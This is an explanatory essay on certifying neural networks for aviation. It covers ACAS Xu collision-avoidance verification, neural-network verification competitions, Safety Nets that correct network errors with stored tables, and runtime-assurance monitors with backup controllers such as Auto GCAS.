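Large airliners must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. It also produces many unnecessary alerts. Its intended successor is the ACAS X family. ACAS Xa gives vertical advice on crewed aircraft, and ACAS Xu, for drones, also advises turns.

Engineers computed the advice of ACAS X instead of writing it as a list of rules. They described an encounter as a series of decisions under uncertainty, set a high penalty for a collision and a lower one for an alert, and had a computer find the best advice for each situation. The result is a table with a score for every possible advisory in every listed situation. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and gives the advisory with the best score.

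This table is too big for a flight management computer's memory. According to Christensen and colleagues, the raw output takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a horizontal ACAS Xu table thinned out by a factor of about 180 exceeds 2 gigabytes, while the latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table's scores. In the version that Katz and colleagues studied, 45 small networks totalling less than 3 megabytes replaced the 2-gigabyte table.

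This is an unusually convenient application of machine learning for assurance. The table already gives the right answer at each of its points, the inputs are a few physical quantities, and engineers can state what good behaviour looks like. But the network also responds to inputs between those points, which the table does not cover. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour between the points. Christensen and colleagues note that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, so testing alone would be a poor basis for approval.

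### Reluplex and ten properties

Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each has 300 neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

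Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built for these networks, delays splitting. It treats each neuron's sum and output as separate unknowns and at first ignores the rule that connects them. It looks for values that satisfy the linear equations, then adjusts neurons whose values break that rule. It splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases for a neuron only after adjusting that neuron five times. The researchers found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons often settled all the others.

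Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems about two of the networks, each within 93 seconds. With four hours per problem, the best general-purpose solver completed three and two others completed none. The researchers then tested ten properties that matter for safety or for consistent advice.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Computing time for settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, undecided for 4 | 110 hours |
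| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: always "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in one region each | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |
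| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The settled cases took about ten days of computing in total, which is modest for a certification project, but the time was hard to predict. Properties 7 and 8 concern networks of the same size and similar situations, yet the solver found a counterexample to one and never finished checking the other.

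The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network disagreed with the table. Earlier simulations had shown signs of this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining. Such an input is useful even without a proof, because engineers can replay it, as they can replay failures found by adaptive stress testing.

Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness, meaning that the advice stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given one. They tested five inputs at five distances on one network. The advice stayed constant out to the largest distance around three of the inputs, but a change half that size could alter it around the other two. They also tried to prove that similar inputs give similar scores everywhere, not just near chosen points. This requires two copies of the network in one problem, which doubles the number of neurons, and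 they succeeded only on small networks.

### From advisories to collisions

None of the ten properties requires that the aircraft avoid a collision. A network could give acceptable advice at each moment and still lead an aircraft into a collision, for example by switching between left and right. To rule this out, engineers have to analyse the network together with the aircraft's motion, as a closed loop in which each advisory changes the next input.

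Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, first used verification tools, including Reluplex, to bound the network's outputs. A second program then worked out every way an encounter could develop if the aircraft followed the possible advisories and moved within set limits.

In a made-up example, two aircraft are 60 to 80 metres apart vertically and will pass each other in ten seconds. The verifier has shown that the network advises a climb throughout this range. If the climb adds 2 to 4 metres of separation each second, the aircraft will be 62 to 84 metres apart a second later. The program then checks which advisories the network could give anywhere in the new range, calculates the separation each would produce, and repeats the process until the aircraft pass. If the advice remains "climb", they pass 80 to 120 metres apart, so with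 a collision limit of 30 metres, every encounter that began in the first range is safe.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed response. If the separation could shrink by as much as 4 metres a second, because the pilot reacts late or the other aircraft also climbs, the lower end of the range falls to 20 metres and the proof fails. Because the program keeps only ranges, this failure may be a false alarm caused by a combination of movements that could not happen, but the program does not miss real violations.

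Julian proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe under bounded aircraft dynamics, for both horizontal and vertical manoeuvres. When he relaxed the bounds, he found potentially unsafe encounters. He could restore safety by adding penalties to the network's scores in operation, or by lowering the penalty for an alert. Lowering the alert penalty makes the system alert more readily, which may bring back the nuisance alerts that ACAS X was meant to reduce.

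The proofs also concern simplified systems. The open-source horizontal version fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the ACAS X standards cover up to 10,000 times as many situations as the simplified tables. A manufacturer would have to repeat the proof on the real system, with realistic sensor errors and pilots who sometimes do not comply.

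### What solvers can handle in 2026

Researchers have compared their verification tools in a public competition every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest, which ranked 13 tools on 3,618 questions about 553 networks. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. Most of the tools ran on a rented machine with a single graphics processor, so any avionics company could rent the same equipment.

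The problems show what researchers now attempt.

| Problem set | Adjustable numbers in the network | Inputs | Average time allowed per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Remaining life of mechanical parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 6 minutes |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 15 minutes |
| Recognising objects in pictures of 32 × 32 pixels | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
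| An older full-size picture classifier, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes |

The ACAS Xu questions are the ten properties from 2017. Some originally took days to check, and each now has a limit of 116 seconds. One group produces artificially harder versions of established problems, including ACAS Xu, because it finds many of the originals either too easy or too hard to show differences between modern tools. Its method rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. The size of a network is therefore a poor guide to how long a proof will take, and a team that retrains its model may find that a proof that took minutes no longer finishes.

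The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting and runs both on a graphics processor. Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, used it to measure how many cases such a tool can decide for image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. For each of 10,000 test images, the tool had 1,000 seconds to try to prove that the classifier's answer would stay correct if every colour value changed by a small amount. Across six networks, it left 5 per cent of the 60,000 cases undecided.

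Far fewer pictures had a proof than this suggests. On 32 × 32 pixel pictures, with changes of up to 2 steps on a scale of 255, one network classified 83.5 per cent correctly, but the tool could prove the classification correct and stable for only 66 per cent. With changes of up to 8 steps, the figures for a similar network were 57 and 35 per cent. Making these networks easier to verify had also reduced their accuracy. In an aircraft, a guarantee that is missing for a third of the pictures could satisfy only a very lenient requirement.

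A new version of the competition's specification language can describe several runs of one network, or several networks, in a single question. Engineers need this for requirements that compare outputs, such as "a closer intruder never leads to a weaker warning". The 2026 competition included two sets of ACAS Xu questions that exist only in the new language.

### ForMuLA and the life of a bearing

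In the ForMuLA project ("formal methods use for learning assurance"), EASA and Collins Aerospace investigated whether proofs could help meet EASA's learning-assurance objectives. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises their joint report of April 2023. Their example was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment. Maintenance crews on the ground use the estimate, so a wrong answer does not directly endanger a flight.

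The network reads a series of measurements taken over a period of time. Collins had already submitted the same task to the 2022 verification competition as a test problem, with three kinds of requirement:

- Stability: if between 2 and 16 of the measurements change by 5 to 40 per cent, the estimate moves by no more than a set amount.
- Monotonicity: if a measurement shifts steadily in one direction, by 5 to 20 per cent, the estimate moves in the direction that engineering knowledge predicts.
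- If-then rules: when the measurements lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

The second requirement shows an advantage of proof over testing. Nobody knows the exact remaining life of a bearing in service, so a tester often has no right answer to compare the estimate with. But an engineer knows that more vibration should not lead to a longer estimate, and can check that relationship without knowing the true life.

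An EASA report finds that formal methods can be used to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of the agency's key certification objectives. It does not recommend a particular tool, and it finds that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. The MLEAP project later encountered the same limit.

A companion paper, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, shows this limit in practice. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) wanted to prove properties for all inputs. To make the task feasible, they replaced each property with a collection of local properties around the points of the test set. They first tried an approximate proof at each point, then used simulation to search for counterexamples. They left for future work how closely the local results approximate the global property. Until this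 is known, the argument still depends partly on how well the test set represents operation, a dependence that proofs were supposed to remove.

Collins and others have also applied proof to functions that matter in flight. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Boeing, analysed two of Boeing's network-based systems and obtained either conditions for safe operation or counterexamples. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a set of slides from the same period, describes a check of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. As intended, the aircraft always turned away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. However, it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which is the sort of unintended behaviour that structural coverage fails to expose.

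### Why pictures are harder

A requirement for ACAS Xu can specify "intruder directly ahead" as ranges of distance and angle, because these are the network's own inputs. A camera network's inputs are the brightness values of individual pixels, so proving that it finds the runway in every picture that contains one would require describing all such pictures as a region of pixel values. No known formula does this, and one that did could replace the network.

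Researchers therefore usually start from a picture with a known answer and prove that small changes to its pixels leave the answer correct. Such a proof covers an enormous number of pictures, but nearly all of them look like the original with faint noise. It does not cover the next frame from the same camera. If the aircraft moves enough to shift the edge of a white runway marking by one pixel, some pixels change from dark to bright, far more than the 2 or 8 steps in the experiments above. A proof for each of 10,000 test pictures is good evidence that the network is not sensitive to camera noise, but its performance on other pictures still has to be estimated statistically.

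The network's output also has to be more precise than a label. One of the competition's problems uses a reduced version of YOLO, an object detector that draws boxes around the things it recognises. It requires that, under any small disturbance, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. A landing aid would also need a strict limit on how far the box or the runway's corners may move, because it calculates the aircraft's position from them.

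By a rough calculation, a runway 45 metres wide fills about half a degree of the view from 3 nautical miles. A camera with 2,000 pixels across 60 degrees would show it about 16 pixels wide, and an error of one pixel in that width would change the estimated distance by about 6 per cent, or about 350 metres. The competition's detector works on pictures 52 pixels wide, in which the same runway would cover less than half a pixel if the field of view were the same. Proofs for networks that use such small pictures give little assurance about a detector that could guide a landing.

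Some researchers replace arbitrary pixel changes with camera movements, which have a physical meaning. In the competition's MetaRoom problem, a camera in a room moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees, and the network must still recognise the object in front of it. If a runway is a thousand times as far away as that object, the camera can move about a centimetre with the same effect on the image. But an aircraft flying at 70 metres a second covers a centimetre in about a seventh of a millisecond, and even slight turbulence will turn it by more than 0.00025 degrees.

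The most promising approach for aviation so far uses a second network to generate the pictures. Researchers applied it to a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. They trained a generator to produce the camera picture for a given position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and connected it to the steering network. The combined network has only four inputs, so a requirement can again refer to physical quantities, such as that the steering command stays within set limits for every position and heading in given ranges. A similar competition problem is to check the estimated distance to a vehicle ahead of the camera, in generated pictures of at most 64 × 64 pixels.

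This is closer than pixel noise to what a pilot or an authority would want to know, and it could be extended to estimating an aircraft's position on approach. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce. Two numbers cannot represent every shadow, puddle and patch of worn paint on a taxiway, so the developer still has to show that the generated pictures resemble real ones closely enough, as with any simulator.

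### Rounding errors, faulty tools and wrong properties

Most proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, so then subtracting 100 million gives 0, where exact arithmetic gives 1. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions, which may differ between processors. If a proof shows only that an output stays below a limit by a tiny margin, rounding could push the real output over the limit.

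The verifier also rounds its calculations. Reluplex checked its accumulated rounding error at regular intervals and corrected it when it exceeded one in a million, but Katz and colleagues state that this does not guarantee sound results. At the 2026 competition, organisers had to distinguish counterexamples that clearly break a requirement from those that do so only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still depend on how a particular computer runs the network. Tools can account for rounding, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor, and engineers can require proofs with a comfortable margin. The aircraft's computer will round differently again, so the installed network needs its own evidence.

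Verification tools can also contain ordinary bugs. The competition now includes synthetic questions whose answers the organisers know, in order to catch tools that claim false proofs. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when an extensive search finds no counterexample, and its developer says that such results are unsound. The runner-up, vibecheck, was largely the work of an AI coding assistant over two months. A manufacturer who relies on a tool's result in place of tests must show the authority that the tool is trustworthy. A few tools could ease this burden by producing a proof that a much simpler program can check, an approach that Katz and colleagues proposed in 2017 as future work.

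The most serious objection is that the properties themselves may be wrong. In the ACAS Xu study, 35 of 36 networks broke property 2, and the researchers decided afterwards that this was acceptable. The networks strongly tended to repeat the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" could score worst even with a distant intruder. The property was wrong, or at least stricter than necessary, and the researchers learned this only because the proof failed. If a property is too weak, the proof can succeed without revealing the fault that the property was meant to catch.

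Proving ten properties also leaves much of a network's behaviour unexamined. Complete agreement with the original table would be a much stronger requirement. Christensen and colleagues pursue it by checking the network at every point in the table and storing corrections for its errors. This is possible only because ACAS X has a table to compare the network with.

Cofer, of Collins Aerospace, proposes that simple networks, with a few numerical inputs of known range, could be approved up to level A if the developer follows a full learning-assurance process and justifies the absence of unintended behaviour, for instance by formal methods. He does not expect complex networks, such as those for vision, to meet these objectives yet. The draft industry standard is stricter and limits even simple networks to level C.

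## Checking every case and correcting the errors with a table

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues objected that the ten properties proved for the ACAS Xu networks had no explicit link to the industry standard for that system. The original decision table is part of that standard, so they made the table the requirement. The network has to give the table's advice in every situation, and where it does not, the aircraft uses a stored copy of the table's answer. Researchers call this combination of a network and a table of corrections a Safety Net.

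### Building a Safety Net

1. The developer takes the complete decision table as the specification.
2. The developer trains a network on every entry. There is no separate test set, because the network only has to memorise a known function. Overfitting, normally a fault, is welcome here.
3. A program runs the network on every entry and compares its advisory with the table's.
4. Where the two disagree, the program stores the situation and the table's advisory in a list of corrections.
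5. In flight, the system looks for the current situation in the list first. If it finds the situation there, it gives the stored advisory, and otherwise it runs the network.

The list contains every entry that the network gets wrong, so the two together reproduce the whole table. In effect, this is lossless compression, and a less accurate network only makes the list longer.

Some invented figures show how much memory this can save. Suppose a table has a million entries, each with three inputs and a score for each of five advisories. At 4 bytes per score, the scores take up 20 megabytes. A network with 13,000 adjustable numbers, also at 4 bytes each, takes up 52 kilobytes. If the network agrees with the table on 98 per cent of the entries, the other 20,000 need corrections. Each correction takes 4 bytes for each input and 1 for the advisory, so the list of corrections takes up 260 kilobytes.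 The network and list together take up 312 kilobytes, about a 64th of the memory needed for the original scores.

Much of this saving comes from discarding the scores. A table that lists only the best advisory for each situation, in a fixed order, needs 1 byte per entry, or 1 megabyte. The Safety Net is only about three times smaller than this table, and would be larger than it if the network got more than about 7 per cent of the entries wrong.

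### Proving agreement over boxes

Damour and colleagues divided the range of possible situations into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries. For each box, they used verification tools to determine which advisories the network could give anywhere inside. A box passed if the table gave each of those advisories at one or more corners. A fast approximate tool took about 15 minutes per network, and exact solvers then took 48 to 63 hours to check the boxes it could not settle. The boxes that failed went into the list of corrections.

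To make this feasible, the researchers considered only pairs of aircraft with no vertical separation and fixed both speeds. That left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. The full five-dimensional input space has about 36.8 billion boxes, roughly 120,000 times as many. At the same rate, the exact solvers would need more than 600 years to check them all.

According to Christensen and colleagues, the best networks in this study agreed with the table on 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of its entries, and the corrections took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes. They also report network sizes of 122 to 218 megabytes, which is hard to believe because a network with six layers of 50 neurons has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, and 122 megabytes would hold over 2,000 such networks. Pagetti (2023), a co-author of the earlier study, gives 3 megabytes for the networks that replace the 4-gigabyte table.

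A proof over boxes covers every input, including those between table entries, but it is less strict where the advice changes. Suppose the table advises a strong left turn when the intruder is 5,000 feet away and a weak left turn at 7,000 feet. The network passes if it gives either advisory at each distance in that range, so it could give the weak turn at 5,000 feet, contrary to the table. About 13 per cent of the boxes had corners with different advice, and the choice of advice is most delicate in these situations.

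### Checking every grid point

DLR's researchers check individual table entries instead of boxes. *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024) described a general format for the list of corrections and ways to search it quickly in flight. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026), Christensen and colleagues built complete Safety Nets for two open-source systems, one horizontal and one vertical. Julian had presented these systems as simplified examples because parts of ACAS X were not public.

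| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs to each network | Distance, direction and relative heading of the intruder | Relative altitude, both vertical speeds, time to closest approach |
| Hidden layers and neurons | 3 layers of 100 | 5 layers of 100 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
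| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.5 MB | 221.4 MB |
| Total | 4.8 MB | 222.8 MB |

Before settling on these designs, the researchers tried networks with two to seven hidden layers and 25 to 200 neurons per layer, training each version five times. Three to five layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best. Extra neurons mainly made the results less consistent from one training run to the next. In small networks, training only to pick the best advisory, rather than to reproduce every score, cut the typical number of corrections by a factor of at least ten. Training the final networks took about 77 hours for the horizontal system and 269 hours for the vertical one, on a single workstation.

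The finished systems took about 20 and 46 microseconds per answer on the workstation's processor. ACAS X has to give only one answer per second, which leaves plenty of time even on slower avionics processors. At the workstation's speeds, checking every entry would take less than a minute for the horizontal system and about half an hour for the vertical one.

The two Safety Nets are about 860 and 18 times smaller than the 4 gigabytes that the ACAS X table needs. This comparison overstates the saving, because the 4 gigabytes are for the real system's table and the Safety Nets reproduce much smaller, simplified tables. Those have about 2.2 million and 36.5 million entries. Stored as one best advisory per entry, they would take up about 2 and 35 megabytes, less than the Safety Nets. With every score included, at 4 bytes each, they would take up about 41 and 1,250 megabytes, so in a fair comparison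 the Safety Nets are about nine and six times smaller.

Most of the vertical system's memory use comes from an inefficient format for storing corrections. Each correction takes up about 280 bytes, partly because the researchers prioritized files that an auditor can inspect. They calculate that 17 bytes would be enough, which would reduce the total to an estimated 20 megabytes. The typical vertical network made far fewer errors than the typical horizontal one, but the vertical average is worse, so a few of the nine vertical networks probably account for most of the corrections.

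### Inputs between the grid points

Christensen and colleagues describe their Safety Nets as 100 per cent correct, which means they agree with the table at every grid point. Aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point, so the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid value before consulting the list or the network. The network therefore never receives an input the developers did not check. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) also proposes rounding inputs in a way that preserves the table's grid.

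Rounding completes the check of the network, but it changes the behaviour of the system. The original ACAS X blends the scores of the surrounding entries. Suppose the scores are as follows, with the highest score winning:

| Distance | Strong left | Weak left | Clear of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 feet | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 7,000 feet | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| 6,000 feet, blended | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The blended table advises a weak left turn at 6,000 feet, a sensible compromise that is not the best advisory at either of the entries being blended. A system that rounds to the nearest entry would switch directly from a strong turn to no turn. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, point out that blending can select an advisory that is not the best at any surrounding entry.

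Rounding can also shift the intruder's apparent position considerably. In the horizontal system, the listed directions are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 21,000 feet away, that is a sideways shift of up to about 1,650 feet. By comparison, ACAS X counts aircraft as nearly colliding when they are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The listed distances are much closer together at short range, but the directions remain 9 degrees apart.

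The 2021 work on rounding cites simulations in which a system that used the nearest table entry gave effective advice. That is encouraging, but simulations don't cover every case, as exhaustive checking was supposed to. Applying a closed-loop analysis like Julian's to the rounded advice could show whether encounters still end safely. Christensen and colleagues leave it to future work to extend their guarantee from points to the intervals between them.

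### Errors in the table itself

A Safety Net reproduces the table's mistakes along with its good advice. Jeannin and colleagues searched for such mistakes in a development version of the ACAS X table for airliners. For each advisory, they described the situations in which a pilot who follows it is guaranteed to avoid a near collision with the other aircraft, and they proved the description correct with a theorem prover. They then compared these descriptions with the table's advice at all 648.6 billion grid points.

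If the pilot reacts after three seconds, the table's advice failed the safety test at 2.3 per cent of the points, or about 15 billion, where a different advisory would have passed. In one case with an immediate reaction, the pilot was climbing and would have passed safely through the intruder's altitude. The table advised against climbing, which put the two aircraft on a collision course and led to a near-collision about 20 seconds later. A major cause was a poor estimate of the time until the aircraft met, and the developers were improving that estimate as a result.

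The analysis behind the 2.3 per cent figure assumed that both aircraft fly straight and that the pilot follows the first advisory for ever, whereas the real system would often correct its advice later. It also left out adjustments that ACAS X makes after consulting the table, for example when the ground is near, so the figure is not an accident rate. Even so, a Safety Net built from that version would have given the same bad advice and still counted as 100 per cent correct.

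Damour and colleagues accepted that matching a standardised table might not be enough to validate the system, so they also developed simulation tests that compare the network-based system with the original table. Using the table as the specification is reasonable if authorities have already accepted the table on other evidence. With the Safety Net, developers then have to show only that compressing the table has not made anything worse.

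### EASA's learning-assurance objectives

Christensen and colleagues say the method fulfils or partially addresses 11 of EASA's objectives. The most difficult is the numerical limit on generalisation, which is zero for a Safety Net because, after rounding, every valid input has already been checked. The same check counts as verification against the requirements, since the table is the requirement, and its completeness is easy to show by counting entries.

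The researchers made the mapping themselves, and parts of it are weaker than others. EASA's proposed Issue 3 splits the objective on generalisation into a limit stated in advance and a limit verified afterwards. The exhaustive check meets the second, but the researchers say statistical limits are still too loose for the first. For robustness, the system can detect inputs outside the permitted ranges, but the surrounding system has to decide what to do about them. If a sensor error stays within those ranges, the system can't detect it and will give advice that is correct for the erroneous input rather than the actual situation.

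The check also has to use the same arithmetic as the aircraft's computer. Otherwise, when two advisories have almost equal scores, the network may select a different one on the aircraft than it did in the check, and the list will contain no correction for that case.

Within these limits, the evidence does not depend on how severe a failure would be, because an exhaustive comparison leaves no known disagreement with the table. In principle, a developer could treat the network as compressed data and use conventional methods for the software that rounds the inputs and searches the list. This could support level A if the table itself deserved level A confidence. The draft industry standard makes no exception to its level C limit for this design, although Gabreau and colleagues (2022) used the design in a structured argument based on early drafts of the standard.

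### The size of the real tables

The open-source systems leave out much of what ACAS X must handle, including most aircraft speeds, which go up to about 1,013 feet per second in the standard. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similar grid over the full range would have about 1.2 billion entries for each horizontal network, 22,000 times as many as now. They estimate 130 million for each vertical network, about 32 times as many as now.

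The computer time for such a check looks manageable. At 20 microseconds per entry, checking 1.2 billion entries takes less than seven hours, and repeating this for 40 networks would take about 11 days on one processor. Larger networks would take longer, but a developer can divide the work among many computers.

Memory is a bigger problem. If the full-size horizontal networks still differed from the table on 0.35 per cent of entries, the system would need 168 million corrections. Each correction needs 4 bytes for each of five inputs and 1 byte for the advisory, so the total would be about 3.5 gigabytes. A system with 512 megabytes of memory could hold the corrections only if the networks matched the table on more than 99.95 per cent of entries. Better packing would relax this requirement, and a finer grid may be easier to learn, but nobody has yet shown that a full-size Safety Net fits. Christensen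 and colleagues say that their figures demonstrate a method and do not predict the size of a certified product.

### Functions with a complete specification

The method needs a correct answer for every possible combination of input values, and few enough combinations for a computer to check them all. The number of combinations rises steeply with the number of input variables. With 40 values per variable and 20 microseconds per check, five variables take about half an hour, eight take about four years, and ten take more than 6,000 years. Spreading the work over many computers could make eight variables feasible, but is unlikely to make ten feasible.

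Researchers keep studying collision avoidance because it meets both conditions. Damour and colleagues suggest that the method also suits other systems based on lookup tables, and mention control and navigation as fields where engineers have begun to compress tables with networks. A network that replaces a slow calculation could also qualify, because the developer can run the calculation on the ground to produce the table. Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude adviser replaces such a calculation, but the method would work for it only if it has few enough inputs. The table must always be small enough to check on the ground but too large to carry in the aircraft, because a table that fits on board makes the network unnecessary.

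Functions learned from examples lack a complete table. *Safety of NN Controlled Systems* (Claviere, 2020), a set of slides from Collins Aerospace, describes example data as a specification that covers only individual points. Neither the bearing-life network nor speech recognition meets either condition.

Checking every case is even less feasible for vision. A grey picture of 32 × 32 pixels with 256 levels of brightness has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible versions, and no table gives the runway's position in each. A list of the test pictures in which a runway finder located the runway incorrectly would be useless in flight, because the camera will almost never take exactly the same picture twice.

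## Monitoring the model in flight and switching to a backup

Designers cannot build a table of corrections for a runway finder, but they can accept that the network will make errors in flight and try to stop those errors from endangering the aircraft. In runtime assurance, a monitor runs alongside the network and switches control to a simpler, trusted function before the aircraft breaks a safety limit.

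The idea predates the current interest in machine learning. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to the "simplex architecture", which Seto and colleagues proposed for control systems in 1998. In this design, a high-performance controller runs the system, and a simpler one that engineers fully trust protects against its mistakes. Sha, who applied the scheme to aerospace in 2001, described it as using simplicity to control complexity.

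### Function, monitor, switch and backup

The main industry document is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269-21, from the American standards body ASTM International. Its committee wrote it for unmanned aircraft but expects that parts of it will suit crewed ones. The architecture has five components:

- The complex function is the untrusted part, such as a neural network that steers the aircraft.
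- The input manager checks sensor data before the trusted parts use them, for instance by comparing independent measurements that physics requires to agree.
- The safety monitor compares the aircraft's state, or the network's commands, with set limits.
- The switch passes on one set of commands at a time, either the network's or the backup's.
- The recovery function is the backup, which has to keep the aircraft in a safe state.

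Only the complex function is allowed to lack the usual evidence. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the other components need the assurance level that the network's task would require, which is level A if a wrong steering command could be catastrophic. They can reach that level because they are ordinary programs, which a team can write from requirements and test under DO-178C. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) goes further and proposes using formal methods to prove that the architecture permits only safe behaviour, whatever the network does.

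Such a proof would not depend on the network's weights. Retraining normally invalidates a count of failure-free hours or a proof about the network, but here the safety argument depends mainly on parts that retraining does not change. ASTM intends the architecture to let manufacturers upgrade the untrusted function after the first approval with little recertification. It also tells designers not to use the architecture to make up for a badly designed function.

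The network may control the aircraft only where a monitor can detect trouble and a backup can deal with it. Suppose the monitor works at all speeds above 40 metres a second, but the backup can fly the aircraft only between 50 and 90. The designer must then restrict the network to the backup's range. A second backup that works from 90 to 120 would extend the permitted range to 120.

When ASTM published this edition, it noted that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions. An applicant who follows the standard therefore still has to persuade the authority that the architecture is enough.

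### How early the monitor must act

The aircraft must never cross its safety bounds, so the monitor has to act at an earlier limit, which ASTM calls the trigger threshold. This threshold has to be far enough inside the bounds to leave time to detect the problem, choose and start the backup, switch over and complete the recovery.

Take an invented aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres above the ground. It is descending at *v* metres a second when the monitor decides to act. Detection and switching take *t* seconds, and the backup then pulls up with an upward acceleration of *a*. The monitor must trigger at a height of

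minimum height + allowance for sensor error + v × t + v² / (2a)

The last two terms are the heights lost during the delay and during the pull-up. With a delay of 1 second, an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared (about half that of gravity) and an allowance of 10 metres, the results are as follows.

| | Steady descent at 20 m/s | Steady descent at 40 m/s | 20 m/s, but the network steepens the descent during the delay |
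|---|---|---|---|
| Lost during the delay | 20 m | 40 m | 22.5 m |
| Lost during the pull-up | 40 m | 160 m | 62.5 m |
| Minimum height and allowance | 40 m | 40 m | 40 m |
| Trigger height | 100 m | 240 m | 125 m |

Doubling the rate of descent more than doubles the trigger height, so a fixed threshold would be either unsafe in steep descents or far too cautious in shallow ones. The last column assumes the network pushes the nose down at 5 metres per second squared until the switch takes control. A designer who assumed a steady descent would set the threshold 25 metres too low for this case. The threshold has to allow for the worst command the network can give during the delay, and limiting the network's authority reduces that allowance.

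Designers also need to choose when the backup returns control to the network. If it does so as soon as the aircraft climbs above 100 metres, a faulty network may make the aircraft descend again at once, and control will alternate between the two. ASTM calls this chattering and tells designers to prevent it. One remedy is to return control only at a greater height, such as 150 metres, or not at all.

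### The record of ground-collision avoidance

The best-known system of this kind keeps fighter pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. This can happen when a pilot loses consciousness in a tight turn, becomes disoriented or concentrates too long on a target. DefenceTalk reports 34 such accidents in US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

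The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses satellite navigation and a stored map of the terrain. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the system scans the terrain around the aircraft's present and projected position and starts a recovery at the last moment when it can still avoid the ground. ASTM's leading example is ground-collision avoidance, with the untrusted function being the pilot, whose licence is some evidence of competence but who can still faint.

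The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. Lockheed Martin developed the system with AFRL, and its *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots. This count is probably higher because it is more recent. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one case in which the system pulled up an F-16 after a trainee from an allied country lost consciousness.

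The system has been on the F-35 since 2019 and should eventually protect more than 3,200 of them. The US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit it to F-16s, the newspaper Maariv reports in *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*. Few other methods for assuring trained models have a comparable record of practical use.

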